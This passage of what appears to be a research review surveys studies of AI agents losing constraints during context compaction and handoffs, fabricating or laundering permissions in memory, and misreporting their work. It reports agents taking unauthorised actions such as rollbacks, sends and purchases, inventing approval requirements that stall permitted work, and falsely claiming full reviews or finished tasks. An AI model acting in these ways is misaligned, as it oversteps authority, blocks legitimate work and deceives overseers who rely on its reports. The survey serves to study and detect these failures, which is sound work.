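Ying and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested whether a missing limit leads to harm during ordinary work. They built simulated workplaces in which an agent has a legitimate task and a permitted way to finish it. Partway through, the agent gains access to a working tool that it isn't authorized to use. In one scenario, the agent is preparing to roll a live service back to an earlier version and must wait for the release owner's approval before doing so.

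The researchers count a run as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action actually changes something in the simulated environment. Considering the action or attempting it unsuccessfully doesn't count. They compared three versions of the agent's history, with 100 runs of each across five models:

- The full history: 0% loss of control.
- A summary that kept the limits: 0%.
- A summary that omitted the limits: 87%.

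In the rollback scenario, all 25 agents without the approval rule went ahead. This closely resembles the missing finance approval in the billing migration described earlier.

The researchers decided what the summaries would leave out, so the experiment measures what follows from an omission, not how often omissions occur. The 87% therefore doesn't estimate how often agents lose control in practice. The four scenarios also had the highest rates of the ten in a previous round, where the average was 62% and the lowest was 20%. The zeros don't hold in every scenario either. In an earlier set of six, agents that could see every limit still broke a limit in 9.3% of runs when a forbidden tool was available. When no such tool was available, no agent broke a limit, regardless of what the summary contained.

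Private information can also leak when a note omits the rule against sharing it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave receiving agents notes that contained a sensitive fact, with or without such a rule. GPT-5-mini revealed the fact in 2 of 48 outputs when the rule was explicit and in all 48 when it was missing. DeepSeek revealed it in 1 and 37. When neither the conversation nor the prompt mentioned privacy, sending agents added a restriction on the sensitive fact in only 3 of 40 notes.

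Keeping a rule somewhere in the record doesn't mean that an agent will follow it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving gpt-oss-120b a choice between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it. With tool-use histories, it chose correctly 46% of the time when it had never seen the constraint, and 65% when the constraint was at the start of the full history. When the researchers appended the constraint to the end of a summary, it chose correctly about 98% of the time. They use these figures to define effective retention, the share of the possible improvement that survives compaction:

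$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{appended}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $c$ is the rate of correct choices, measured with the ordinary summary, with no constraint, and with the constraint appended. The best open-weight set-up chose correctly 60.7% of the time with its ordinary summary, an effective retention of about 28%. The full history would have raised that rate slightly, and a short summary plus one extra line would have raised it much more.

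### Caveats and stated uncertainty

Most of the constraints in these experiments are permissions, prohibitions or instructions about how to work, not caveats about findings. Of the four groups, only Wang, Goyal and colleagues measured such caveats separately. These are hedges such as "probably" and "not confirmed", and they are one of the group's four kinds of "boundary marker". Another term the group uses, "disclosure caveat", means a ban on sharing something, so it appears in the table as a ban.

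| Kind of statement | Number | GPT-5-mini, 25 words | DeepSeek, 25 words |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Who may receive a fact | 24 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Ban on disclosure | 24 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Hedge | 14 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Whose information it is | 10 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

One of the hedged statements reads "Probably caused by a home-network issue; not confirmed". If the note reduces it to "home-network issue", a support agent may stop looking for the cause. The shortened version is still about the right problem, but it no longer shows that the diagnosis was a guess.

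Without a hard word limit, hedges scored 0.94 and 0.84, so the models mostly kept them. With one, the models dropped hedges more readily than bans, plausibly because deleting "probably" saves a word and leaves a fluent sentence.

Still, 14 hedges are too few to give a reliable rate, since changing a single one from fully preserved to absent moves the average by 0.07. The experiment offers some evidence that senders drop uncertainty, but none about what receivers do as a result. Its tests of receiving agents measured whether they revealed private information, not whether they became overconfident after a hedge disappeared.

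These hedges are also simpler than many caveats in real work. In the billing migration, the missing caveat was that the agent had checked only 2% of refunds. A sender could drop that caveat by writing "validation passed", without removing any word like "probably". A judge would notice the loss only by comparing the claim with how much the agent had checked.

The last row of the table also matters for uncertainty. "Alex told me this privately" restricts what the receiver may repeat and identifies the source. A receiver that gets the claim without the attribution can't ask Alex about it, or tell whether a second report comes from someone else.

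### From one agent to two

Only *Facts Without Rules* tests a note that one agent writes for another. In the inbox experiment, CONPACT, the coding sessions and *The Missing Boundary*, a single agent continues from a summary of its own history. Writing such a summary is much like writing a handoff note, so models that drop scope exclusions from summaries for themselves probably don't reliably keep them in notes for others.

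The rates are much less likely to carry over. CONPACT's summaries were on average 182 times shorter than the histories they replaced. In KC and Budathoki's coding experiment, a handoff note replaced a log about 27 times its length. Retention was far better when there was less to condense, so a subagent reporting on a short task should lose fewer constraints than an agent compacting a full day's work.

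A handoff is also riskier than compaction because a receiver in a separate environment may not have the sender's files or tools. After compaction, an agent usually still has both, so it can recover anything it saved.

In the inbox experiment, the instruction to wait was in the user's message, where a summary could drop it. A developer could have protected it from compaction by moving it into the system prompt. But subagents don't inherit that prompt, so if the agent had delegated the clean-up, it would have had to include the instruction in the assignment for the subagent to see it.

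## How a binding requirement becomes a remark

A handoff note can mention a missing approval and still lead the receiver to act without it. In the example from Sun and colleagues described earlier, a user wants a redacted vendor summary sent out before a deadline. The note describes the required security approval as a formality that shouldn't hold up the summary. The receiving agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but requests the send action anyway.

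Nobody gave approval between the review and the attempt to send, so the requirement was still binding. Sun and colleagues use two terms to describe what went wrong. Information has semantic availability if the receiver can still find it in the note, and operational preservation if it still limits what the receiver does. The fact that approval was missing was still in the vendor note, but it no longer limited what the receiver did.

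The idea comes from an earlier position paper, *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, in which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a constraint's loss of operational force "constraint drift". It happens as work passes through memory, delegation and tool use. In their account, a constraint has force when it is available at the moment of action, is tied to the authority the agent is acting under, and can be checked against the action's effects both before and after the action. In one of their examples, a coding agent's rule against deleting anything outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. Sun and colleagues narrowed the idea to a single handoff, where they could measure it.

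### A blocker in four fields

Sun and colleagues represent a blocker as

$$z = (s, q, o, f)$$

In the vendor case, the fields are:

- $s$, the stop status: the summary must not go out yet.
- $q$, the unresolved prerequisite: approval from the security review.
- $o$, the responsible authority: whoever can grant that approval.
- $f$, the permitted fallback: request approval.

They then compare each handoff note $h$ with the fixed blocker $z$, using four measures that each take the value 0 or 1.

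Preservation, $P(h,z)$, is 1 if the note still makes the forbidden action conditional on resolving the blocker. A note fails this test if it drops the fallback or presents the blocker as, for example, a caveat or a later check. Deactivation, $D(h,z)$, is 1 if the note fails the preservation test and there is positive evidence that the blocker was weakened or lost. Only two notes in the main experiment met neither definition.

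Completeness depends on whether each field can be recovered from the note. With $r_k = 1$ when field $k$ is present,

$$C(h,z) = r_s \, r_q \, r_o \, r_f$$

so a single missing field makes the note incomplete. A note can contain all four fields and still treat them as advice, which is why completeness and preservation are separate measures.

The last measure, forbidden action, concerns the receiver. $Y(h;v)$ is 1 if an agent that reads note $h$ and follows policy $v$ selects an action the original task forbids. The definition includes the policy because agents with different instructions can respond differently to the same note.

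### Five ways to weaken a blocker

The main experiment has 1,296 episodes across six model configurations. The tasks are invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log, and each lacks one required approval or permission. In every episode, a reviewer with the full policy correctly identifies this blocker, a model writes the handoff note under one of several conditions, and a separate model call, the receiver, chooses an action. The receiver sees the note, the goal and the list of possible actions, but not the policy.

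The conditions belong to five families:

- Compression shortens the review. In one example, somebody had approved a change for one ticket, and the summary omitted that the approval did not transfer. The approval then appeared to cover a copy of the ticket.
- Plan assimilation puts a plan or a deadline ahead of the blocker, so that a reason to stop looks like an adjustment to work already under way. In one version of the vendor case, redacting the summary counted as enough preparation to share it.
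- Convergence repeats that everyone agrees or that the risk is low. In one example, an expired exception with a different scope became a precedent, and the receiver needed to escalate only if it still had doubts.
- Ownership deferral passes the unresolved approval downstream. An old memory note is left looking like authorisation, and the receiver gets a vague duty to check, with nobody named as the approver.
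- Precedent substitution brings in a similar past case, and the approval given then stands in for the one needed now.

In the control conditions, the note carried the blocker forward directly. The table gives eight of the ten conditions that changed it.

| Condition | Episodes | Notes deactivated | Forbidden action |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Controls | 336 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multihop compression | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
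| Compression that keeps the schema | 72 | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Plan assimilation | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Deadline assimilation | 120 | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Repeated low-risk framing | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Consensus framing | 120 | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Ownership deferral | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Precedent substitution | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Deactivation includes omission as well as distortion, so 97.2% is not the share of notes that turned a requirement into a remark. Multihop compression removed the prerequisite from 73.6% of notes. By subtraction, at least 23.6% of all notes, or about a quarter of the deactivated ones, were deactivated but still mentioned the missing approval. The same calculation for the 120-episode conditions gives about a quarter. The true share could be much higher, but the published figures support only a lower bound.

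### Why the more damaged notes did less harm

Multihop compression deactivated more notes than ownership deferral did but led to only about half as many forbidden actions. If every forbidden action followed a deactivated note, then 33% of the notes that compression deactivated led to a forbidden action, compared with 79% for ownership deferral.

Sun and colleagues explain that the outcome depends on the receiver's policy as well as the note. In this experiment, the receiver had instructions to treat the note as authoritative. It had to use the fallback if the note stated an explicit blocker or a duty to check for approval, but a caveat alone did not require this. Ownership deferral turns a firm duty into an optional check, which the receiver may skip under these instructions, and also adds what looks like permission.

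Compression mostly removes information. The stop status was missing from 86.1% of the multihop notes and the responsible authority from 88.9%, but the fallback was missing from only 54.2%. Nearly half of the notes still contained this safe alternative, and a receiver could choose it without knowing why it was necessary. This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two conditions also differed in the number of episodes and in how the notes were generated.

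A separate comparison tested compression procedures over 48 episodes each. A light summary deactivated 25.0% of notes and led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff deactivated every note and led to forbidden actions in 54.2% of episodes. A heavier procedure also deactivated every note, but led to forbidden actions in 83.3% of episodes. It added language suggesting that everyone had agreed to deliver, which may explain the increase. However, the number of simulated hops and the schema also changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

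### Repairing the note

Sun and colleagues next added fields to damaged notes to see which ones changed the receiver's behaviour. Each row below covers 64 episodes.

| Information added | Prerequisite in the note | Forbidden action |
| :- | -: | -: |
| None | 28.1% | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite only | 100.0% | 73.4% |
| Responsible authority only | 39.1% | 21.9% |
| Fallback only | 37.5% | 10.9% |
| Stop label only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
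| All four fields | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Adding the prerequisite made the missing approval visible in every note, but the receiver still chose a forbidden action in 73.4% of episodes. This is the study's clearest evidence that including the information in a note isn't enough to prevent forbidden actions.

The stop label succeeded by triggering a rule already in the receiver's instructions, which said to use the fallback when a note contained an explicit blocker. A receiver without that rule might respond less reliably. Adding the fallback to a note could also change the action the note recommended, which probably accounts for some of the fallback's effect.

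These repairs used freshly generated notes in each row. In a stricter test, the researchers used the same 64 damaged notes for every repair and ran each note through two executor routes, giving 128 runs per repair. Without repair, receivers recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers inserted all four fields, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. When they left out the stop label, recognition was 40.6% and forbidden actions occurred in 7.0% of runs. When they left out any one of the other fields instead, recognition stayed above 90% and forbidden actions stayed at zero.

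### A safe outcome from a damaged note

The researchers also changed the receiver's instructions while keeping those 64 notes the same. A mild prompt to check the visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 109 runs (85.2%) to 2 (1.6%). A strict authorisation prompt, a simulated permission lookup and an instruction to request human approval each reduced them to zero.

Nobody had edited the notes, so they were no better than before, and 95.3% still counted as deactivated. Testing only the final action would have given this system a nearly perfect score. The damage matters if the note is used again. Another agent might read it without the authorisation prompt, or a planner might copy its wording into the next plan, and either would start from a record in which the approval was optional. Sun and colleagues didn't test that further handoff, so the experiment shows that the damage is hidden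 but not how often it later causes harm.

The prompt is still very effective for a developer who needs to prevent one dangerous action today. It works when the agent is about to act, even if the sender wrote a poor note. The choice between repairing notes and checking permissions separately comes up again with the general repair methods.

### What the rates can and can't tell us

The researchers designed the experiment to produce weakened notes. Each condition introduced a particular pressure or framing, so 76.7% is the rate at which ownership deferral deactivated blockers when it was imposed, and doesn't estimate how often agents defer ownership on their own. The researchers also simulated the hops in the 72-episode conditions by having one model response contain both the sequence of stages and the final note.

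The instruction to treat caveats as non-blocking matters even more for the forbidden-action rates. The instruction is plausible, since an agent that stopped at every caveat would finish very little. But it is also dangerous, because it tells the receiver not to stop for a requirement that has been weakened into a caveat. Changing the receiver's prompt nearly eliminated forbidden actions, even with the same notes.

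Results also varied widely between models. The six configurations include DeepSeek V4 Pro twice, once with extended reasoning and once without. Together, these two account for about 219 of the 272 forbidden actions, or four in five, as calculated from the published rates. GPT-5.4-mini deactivated 22.7% of blockers but took no forbidden actions. These rates include the control episodes. In a smaller validation set, GPT-5.4 deactivated 2.9% of blockers without extended reasoning and 17.6% with it, so more reasoning doesn't guarantee a better handoff.

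The distinction between good and bad notes is better supported. Five other models judged 240 notes without seeing the condition or the outcome. By majority vote, they found deactivation in 1.6% of notes from the control and schema-preserving conditions, compared with 90.4% of the weakened or partly repaired notes. They matched the original scoring in only 65% of cases on whether a note identified the responsible authority, so the figures for that field are less reliable.

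Unauthorised actions were much less common in an experiment where researchers did not deliberately weaken the requirement. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 600 office tasks, giving them access both to the tools they needed and to tools the user had reserved. In one task, agents prepare a batch of vendor payments but must not issue any before the user approves. Supervisor hierarchies took a reserved action in 2.7% to 19.8% of tasks, depending on the number of levels. Networks of peers did so in 0.6% to 0.8%, and a single agent in at most 1%.

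The single-agent result suggests that models usually respect such a boundary when they receive the user's request directly. Delegation through supervisors makes violations more common, even when nobody tells the supervisors to reassure their subagents. Peer networks were safer but completed only 85.7% to 87.0% of tasks, while the hierarchies completed 93.9% to 98.6%. The violation rates aren't field frequencies either, since the tasks are synthetic and each one puts forbidden tools within reach, but they are probably a better guide to ordinary delegation than the rates from Sun and colleagues.

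### Permissions and requirements that nobody gave

A summary can also state a rule or permission that was never in the record. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for both kinds of error in the summaries agents write for themselves at compaction. The tasks involved customer records, reports and code, and each had a permission ledger that listed which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to confirmation by a named person. Because the ledger was independent of the model, Chu could check each claim in a summary against the actual permission.

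A rule-based program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers then judged them. On new instances of tasks held back from development, Chu counted a claim only if both readers confirmed it:

| Model | Summaries | Unsupported restriction | Unsupported authorisation |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |

The true rates may be higher because nobody read the summaries that the program didn't flag. The AI readers also seem to have been cautious. Chu labelled a sample of 60 items from an earlier test set without AI help and judged 12 items unsupported that the AI readers had not confirmed. Larger models had similar or lower rates. For Kimi K2.6, the readers confirmed restrictions in 0.3% of summaries and authorisations in none.

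Many of the invented restrictions began with a misunderstanding. In one task, the agent asked to publish to "release notes for version 4.2", but no target had that name, so the system rejected the request. The summary then included the false claim that publishing the release notes needed explicit approval. The agent could publish to the correct target, release-notes, without asking anyone.

False authorisations often came from withdrawn approvals. In another task, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval. The summary still listed him as approving the change, provided that a maintenance window had opened. Others came from remarks by people with no power to approve anything, such as a colleague's comment that changes to scheduled jobs don't need approval.

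Chu also describes two OpenAI reports on summaries written during training. In one, the agent continuing the work followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up. In the other, OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. These figures cover a different kind of problem, but they suggest that agents in larger systems also write unsupported instructions to themselves.

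### Whether the invented sentence changes behaviour

An unsupported sentence might do no harm if the next agent ignores it or would have behaved the same way without it. To test this, Chu restored the environment to the moment of compaction and ran the continuing agent four times with the original summary and four times with the unsupported sentences replaced by neutral filler.

For restrictions, Chu found no clear effect in the test specified in advance. Agents asked for unnecessary or misdirected confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summaries and in 119 of 148 with the filler ($p = 0.58$, so chance could easily explain the difference). In a follow-up on new task instances, the count fell from 121 to 106 of 156 runs ($p = 0.027$), but this result depended heavily on a few task templates. Removing either of two groups of cases raised the $p$-value to 0.096. A further planned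 check of when the effect appears was also not significant.

The release-notes case helps explain this. The agent asked for confirmation in all four runs with the original summary and in all four after the filler replaced the false requirement. It still didn't know the correct target, because deleting the requirement didn't supply the fact it was missing when it made the requirement up. It stopped asking once Chu rewrote the sentence to say that publishing to release-notes needed no approval.

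False authorisations had a more worrying effect, although the evidence is thin. Across two sets of replays, unauthorised actions fell from 24 of 120 runs to 7 when filler replaced the false approval. Chu decided to combine those sets after seeing results, and all ten cases that improved came from gpt-oss-20b. In a later set, unauthorised actions fell from 17 of 48 runs to 11, which wasn't statistically significant.

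In the development tasks, Chu traced 46 of 64 invented restrictions to earlier reasoning in which the agent had linked approval with the action, often as a guess such as "I might need approval". In the summary, the guess became a requirement. Here a remark gained force, the reverse of the vendor case. However, the trace relies on matching words and doesn't prove that the earlier guess caused the later sentence.

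The original system prompt included the vague statement "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a statement that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. Unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8% of summaries on the development tasks, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on the held-out tasks. Agents requested the approvals they needed about as often as before, in 2,199 of 3,840 held-out episodes compared with 2,205. The new statement was true in these tasks because every required approval was written down. In an organisation with unwritten rules, it could discourage agents from asking for approval when they should.

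### When a claim gains authority

A statement can also gain force when a summary keeps its content but drops its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stored memory that the user lives in Seattle. An agent may update the user's profile if the user said this, but not if it came from a third-party report, and the stored sentence can be identical in both cases.

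The researchers created 350 pairs of histories that differed only in who had made a claim, then had seven models each write memories under seven sets of instructions. Models upgraded the authority of some claims in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. On average, they kept 26.0% of the claims that lacked authority and upgraded 17.8% of them all, or about two thirds of those they kept. In the remaining combination, the model kept none of these claims, so it had none to upgrade.

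When the instructions required models to retain the claim, the upgrade rate was 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, uncertainty and endorsement reduced it to 9.9%, with almost no change in how many claims survived. The exact rates depend on the study's permission policy, under which tool outputs can't authorise an action. Some real systems would let certain tools authorise actions.

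These upgrades are far more common than the invented permissions Chu found, partly because every history was built around a claim whose source mattered. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, give another likely reason why studies differ. They tested how agents keep track of changing permissions in memory. In one case, a buyer is allowed to order lunches and coffee from a supplier for up to $6,000, until an amendment limits the permission to lunches. An accounting record then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory writer treats the accounting category as a permission, and a second agent orders the refreshments.

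The table shows how often agents carried out unauthorised requests, averaged over procurement, cybersecurity and finance.

| Form of memory | Written once from the full history | Updated block by block |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Free text | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Structured records | 0.8% | 27.7% |

Chu's agents wrote one summary from their full history, which is closer to the left-hand column. The studies use different denominators, so their similar percentages don't confirm each other. But Cerruti and colleagues compared the two methods on the same cases, and the low error rate for a single summary didn't carry over to a memory that an agent kept revising. Structured records offered no protection during those revisions, even though each had to follow a schema and cite its sources. In finance, where the result was worst, 45.4% of unauthorised requests were falsely authorised with structured records.

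Cerruti and colleagues traced the false permissions to two causes. Writers sometimes treated a restatement of an old permission as a new grant. In a controlled test, false authority appeared for 0.5% of unauthorised requests when there were no such restatements and for 17.5% when there were two. In other cases, the writer produced an invalid update, so the program kept the previous version of the memory, including a permission that had already been revoked.

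Agents acted on the false permission in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and repeated the requests, agents took an unauthorised action in only 1 of 390 trials. This is much stronger causal evidence than Chu's replays provide, although the requests were chosen to test exactly the disputed permission.

An agent's own activity log can create the same confusion. After each request, the researchers added a line to the history recording the agent's decision, and the memory writer then processed it. Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's log lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no relevant content. Most of the errors came from reading an order, a refusal or an escalation as permission. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points, but the share of permitted requests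 that the agents carried out fell by 14.3 percentage points.

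## Reports that pass every format check but misstate the work

Some of the false permissions that Cerruti and colleagues found were in records that followed a schema and cited their sources. Similarly, an agent reporting on its own work can fill in every field as the format requires and still give the receiver a false idea of what it did.

### What a schema can check

A schema check can confirm that a status is one of three permitted words but, as in the billing migration, it doesn't compare the note with the record, so it can't detect a false status.

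Adding a field for evidence helps less than one might expect, because an agent can fill it with real evidence that doesn't support its claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The health result was real but came from an older version of the code, and the new build had not started. If the schema had required a version identifier, the agent could still have supplied a genuine one in the right format.

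A schema can even make an accurate report harder to write. If the validation field allows only "passed" or "failed", an agent that checked a small sample cannot report that. Adding "partly checked" would help a careful agent, but it would not stop a careless one from reporting "passed".

Searching the sender's files for each reported value is a stricter test, but it also fails. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) tried this test on papers written by AI research agents in *Beyond fabrication*. The test accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in another, mostly because the agents had taken real values from the wrong place.

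### Four kinds of misstatement

- Unfinished work called done. An agent had to replace text boxes for domain names with dropdown menus. It updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still used text boxes.
- A partial check offered as proof. An agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real software, where it started in 19 milliseconds. The agent said the plugin should start normally, and the user's next attempt hung.
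- A right number attached to the wrong thing. An agent's paper gave 0.9992 as the fidelity of its new method. The agent had measured that value for the baseline.
- An action reported but never taken. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, paraphrase a Reddit user who discovered that one of 15 files had not been updated, although the agent had reported otherwise.

### How often reports are wrong

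Yang and colleagues drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logs that developers working on public code agreed to share. They took at most one work report from each session, which left 435 usable reports. One researcher compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

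A claim counts as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. The lack of a test was not enough on its own to make a claim unfaithful. The published accuracy figures imply that about one in five of the claims the researchers could settle was unfaithful, which is lower than the share of reports containing unfaithful claims.

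Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 user complaints about agents mishandling delegated work. Of these, 679 (10.3%) described execution misrepresentation, in which an agent gives a false account of its own actions. It was the fourth most common of 23 categories.

The 10.3% figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many agent reports are false. People rarely post about runs that went well, and they can't complain about a false report they don't notice. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of the users asked about it had experienced it. The users rated execution misrepresentation as severe and hard to notice, so complaints probably undercount it.

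### Success that the record doesn't support

To classify agents' false claims, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases, starting from 1,221 passages that other researchers had marked as inaccurate self-reporting in SWE-chat. They kept only cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem, which left 395 claims. For 56 of these, the logs were not enough to establish what had happened. Two researchers sorted the other 339 into 11 subtypes, with an average kappa of 0.757.

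Of the 339 claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the success of the task. They fall into three slightly overlapping subtypes:

| What the agent overstated | Claims | Share of 339 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| How much of the required work it had finished | 110 | 32.4% |
| Which conditions the result could handle | 71 | 20.9% |
| What an edit or intermediate check proved | 56 | 16.5% |

In an example of the second row, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The search page still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default. The agent had made the change it reported, but searching again did not show every finding.

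The other claims misreported observations, credited evidence to the wrong source or version, or gave faulty technical explanations. Overstated success may be over-represented, because the 69.3% is based only on claims that somebody noticed. A user can find out that "it works" is false by running the program, but might never recount a list to check a reported total.

A report can make a false claim alongside many true ones. In one case, an agent was working on a pull request, a proposed code change that a contributor had submitted from a personal copy of the repository. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's copy. The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name,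 which didn't help, and then pushed the work to the right repository.

A handoff form for this job could have recorded the tests passed and the branch pushed accurately and still given the wrong status. Finding the error required checking the pull request itself. Across the challenged cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (medians of 3 turns and 5.6 minutes).

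### Files that nobody opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, set tasks that agents could finish and checked whether they did. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five review jobs:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files);
- a security review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files);
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files);
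- a check of mathematical proofs (240 files);
- a sprint plan drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files).

Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Each proprietary model ran in its maker's command-line tool, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Agents were prompted to state how they had scoped the review. Each job's material fit within every proprietary model's context window.

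The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent or a subagent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. A judging model found that some reports from those runs admitted the gap, some did not mention it, and others falsely claimed a full review. The researchers call the last two kinds of report misleading.

| Model | Runs with an unread file | Incomplete runs: false claim | Incomplete runs: gap not mentioned | Incomplete runs: misleading in total |
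| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
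| GLM-5.3 | 60.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.0% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

The per-model rates of 59% to 96% are shares of incomplete runs. Of all 1,140 runs, 54.6% ended in a misleading report.

In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proof files in full, but it had opened only one. Other reports were misleading even though every sentence in them was true. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, and a receiver that checked the number would find it correct, but the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

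The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32.4% of them in runs where they touched every file and 58.2% in runs where they falsely claimed a full review. The difference comes mainly from how much the agents read, and probably not from the false claim itself. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the most, 76.8%, partly because such admissions were most common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. But anyone who read those reports knew that more work remained.

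These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thorough reading after simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the jobs mainly by testing Claude Opus.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied come from a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. The researchers hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 submissions. Of those numbers, 158 were traceable to the right result, 53 were unsupported, and 45 were settings or extraction errors.

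Of those 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agents' files, but for a different experiment, metric or run. The other 6 had no supporting entry. Weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers puts the first group at 81% of unsupported numbers, though most numbers in the papers were traceable.

Some mistakes were close to the truth, such as reporting one run's result as the average over three. In one of the stranger cases, a paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the resources a quantum operation needs, but the matching value in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

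An agent may have computed a number while writing and never saved it, or copied it from earlier literature, so a number with no source isn't necessarily invented.

### Comparing claims with the record

Software can catch many of these errors if it has the log as well as the report. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and checks drawn from their 11 subtypes. It picks out the claims in a report and judges each against the log up to that point, citing evidence. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

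| Result on unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Baseline |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |

The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the baseline. The published rates imply that FaithDetector missed about 63 unfaithful claims and raised about 42 false alarms. One false alarm concerned a file that a successful install command normally creates. The agent hadn't listed the file afterwards, and FaithDetector did not infer that it existed. The researchers warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

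Alfaqeeh and colleagues took a different approach that needs no language model. Their checker finds stored values that match a reported number, then scores how well the words around the number match the label of each value:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of words around the number in the paper, and $E$ is the set of words in the stored value's label and file path. The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and exceeds the scores of up to ten decoys, slightly altered versions of the number. An entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry labelled half-chain entropy, scored 0.38 and passed. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

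Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers in the papers, so a receiver that treated every uncertified number as false would wrongly reject the other two-thirds.

Both tools need access to the sender's log or files. A receiver that has only the handoff note can't use either of them.

### When the reader is another agent

Agents wrote most of these reports for people. Developers read the coding reports, users asked for the reviews, and the research papers imitate papers written for people. The rates measure how often agents misreport to people, so applying them to messages between agents is an inference.

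The closest measurement comes from a second experiment by Smyth and colleagues, in which six Claude and GPT models did the same five jobs. The researchers required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

| Outcome | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Runs with every file touched | 43.0% | 67.5% |
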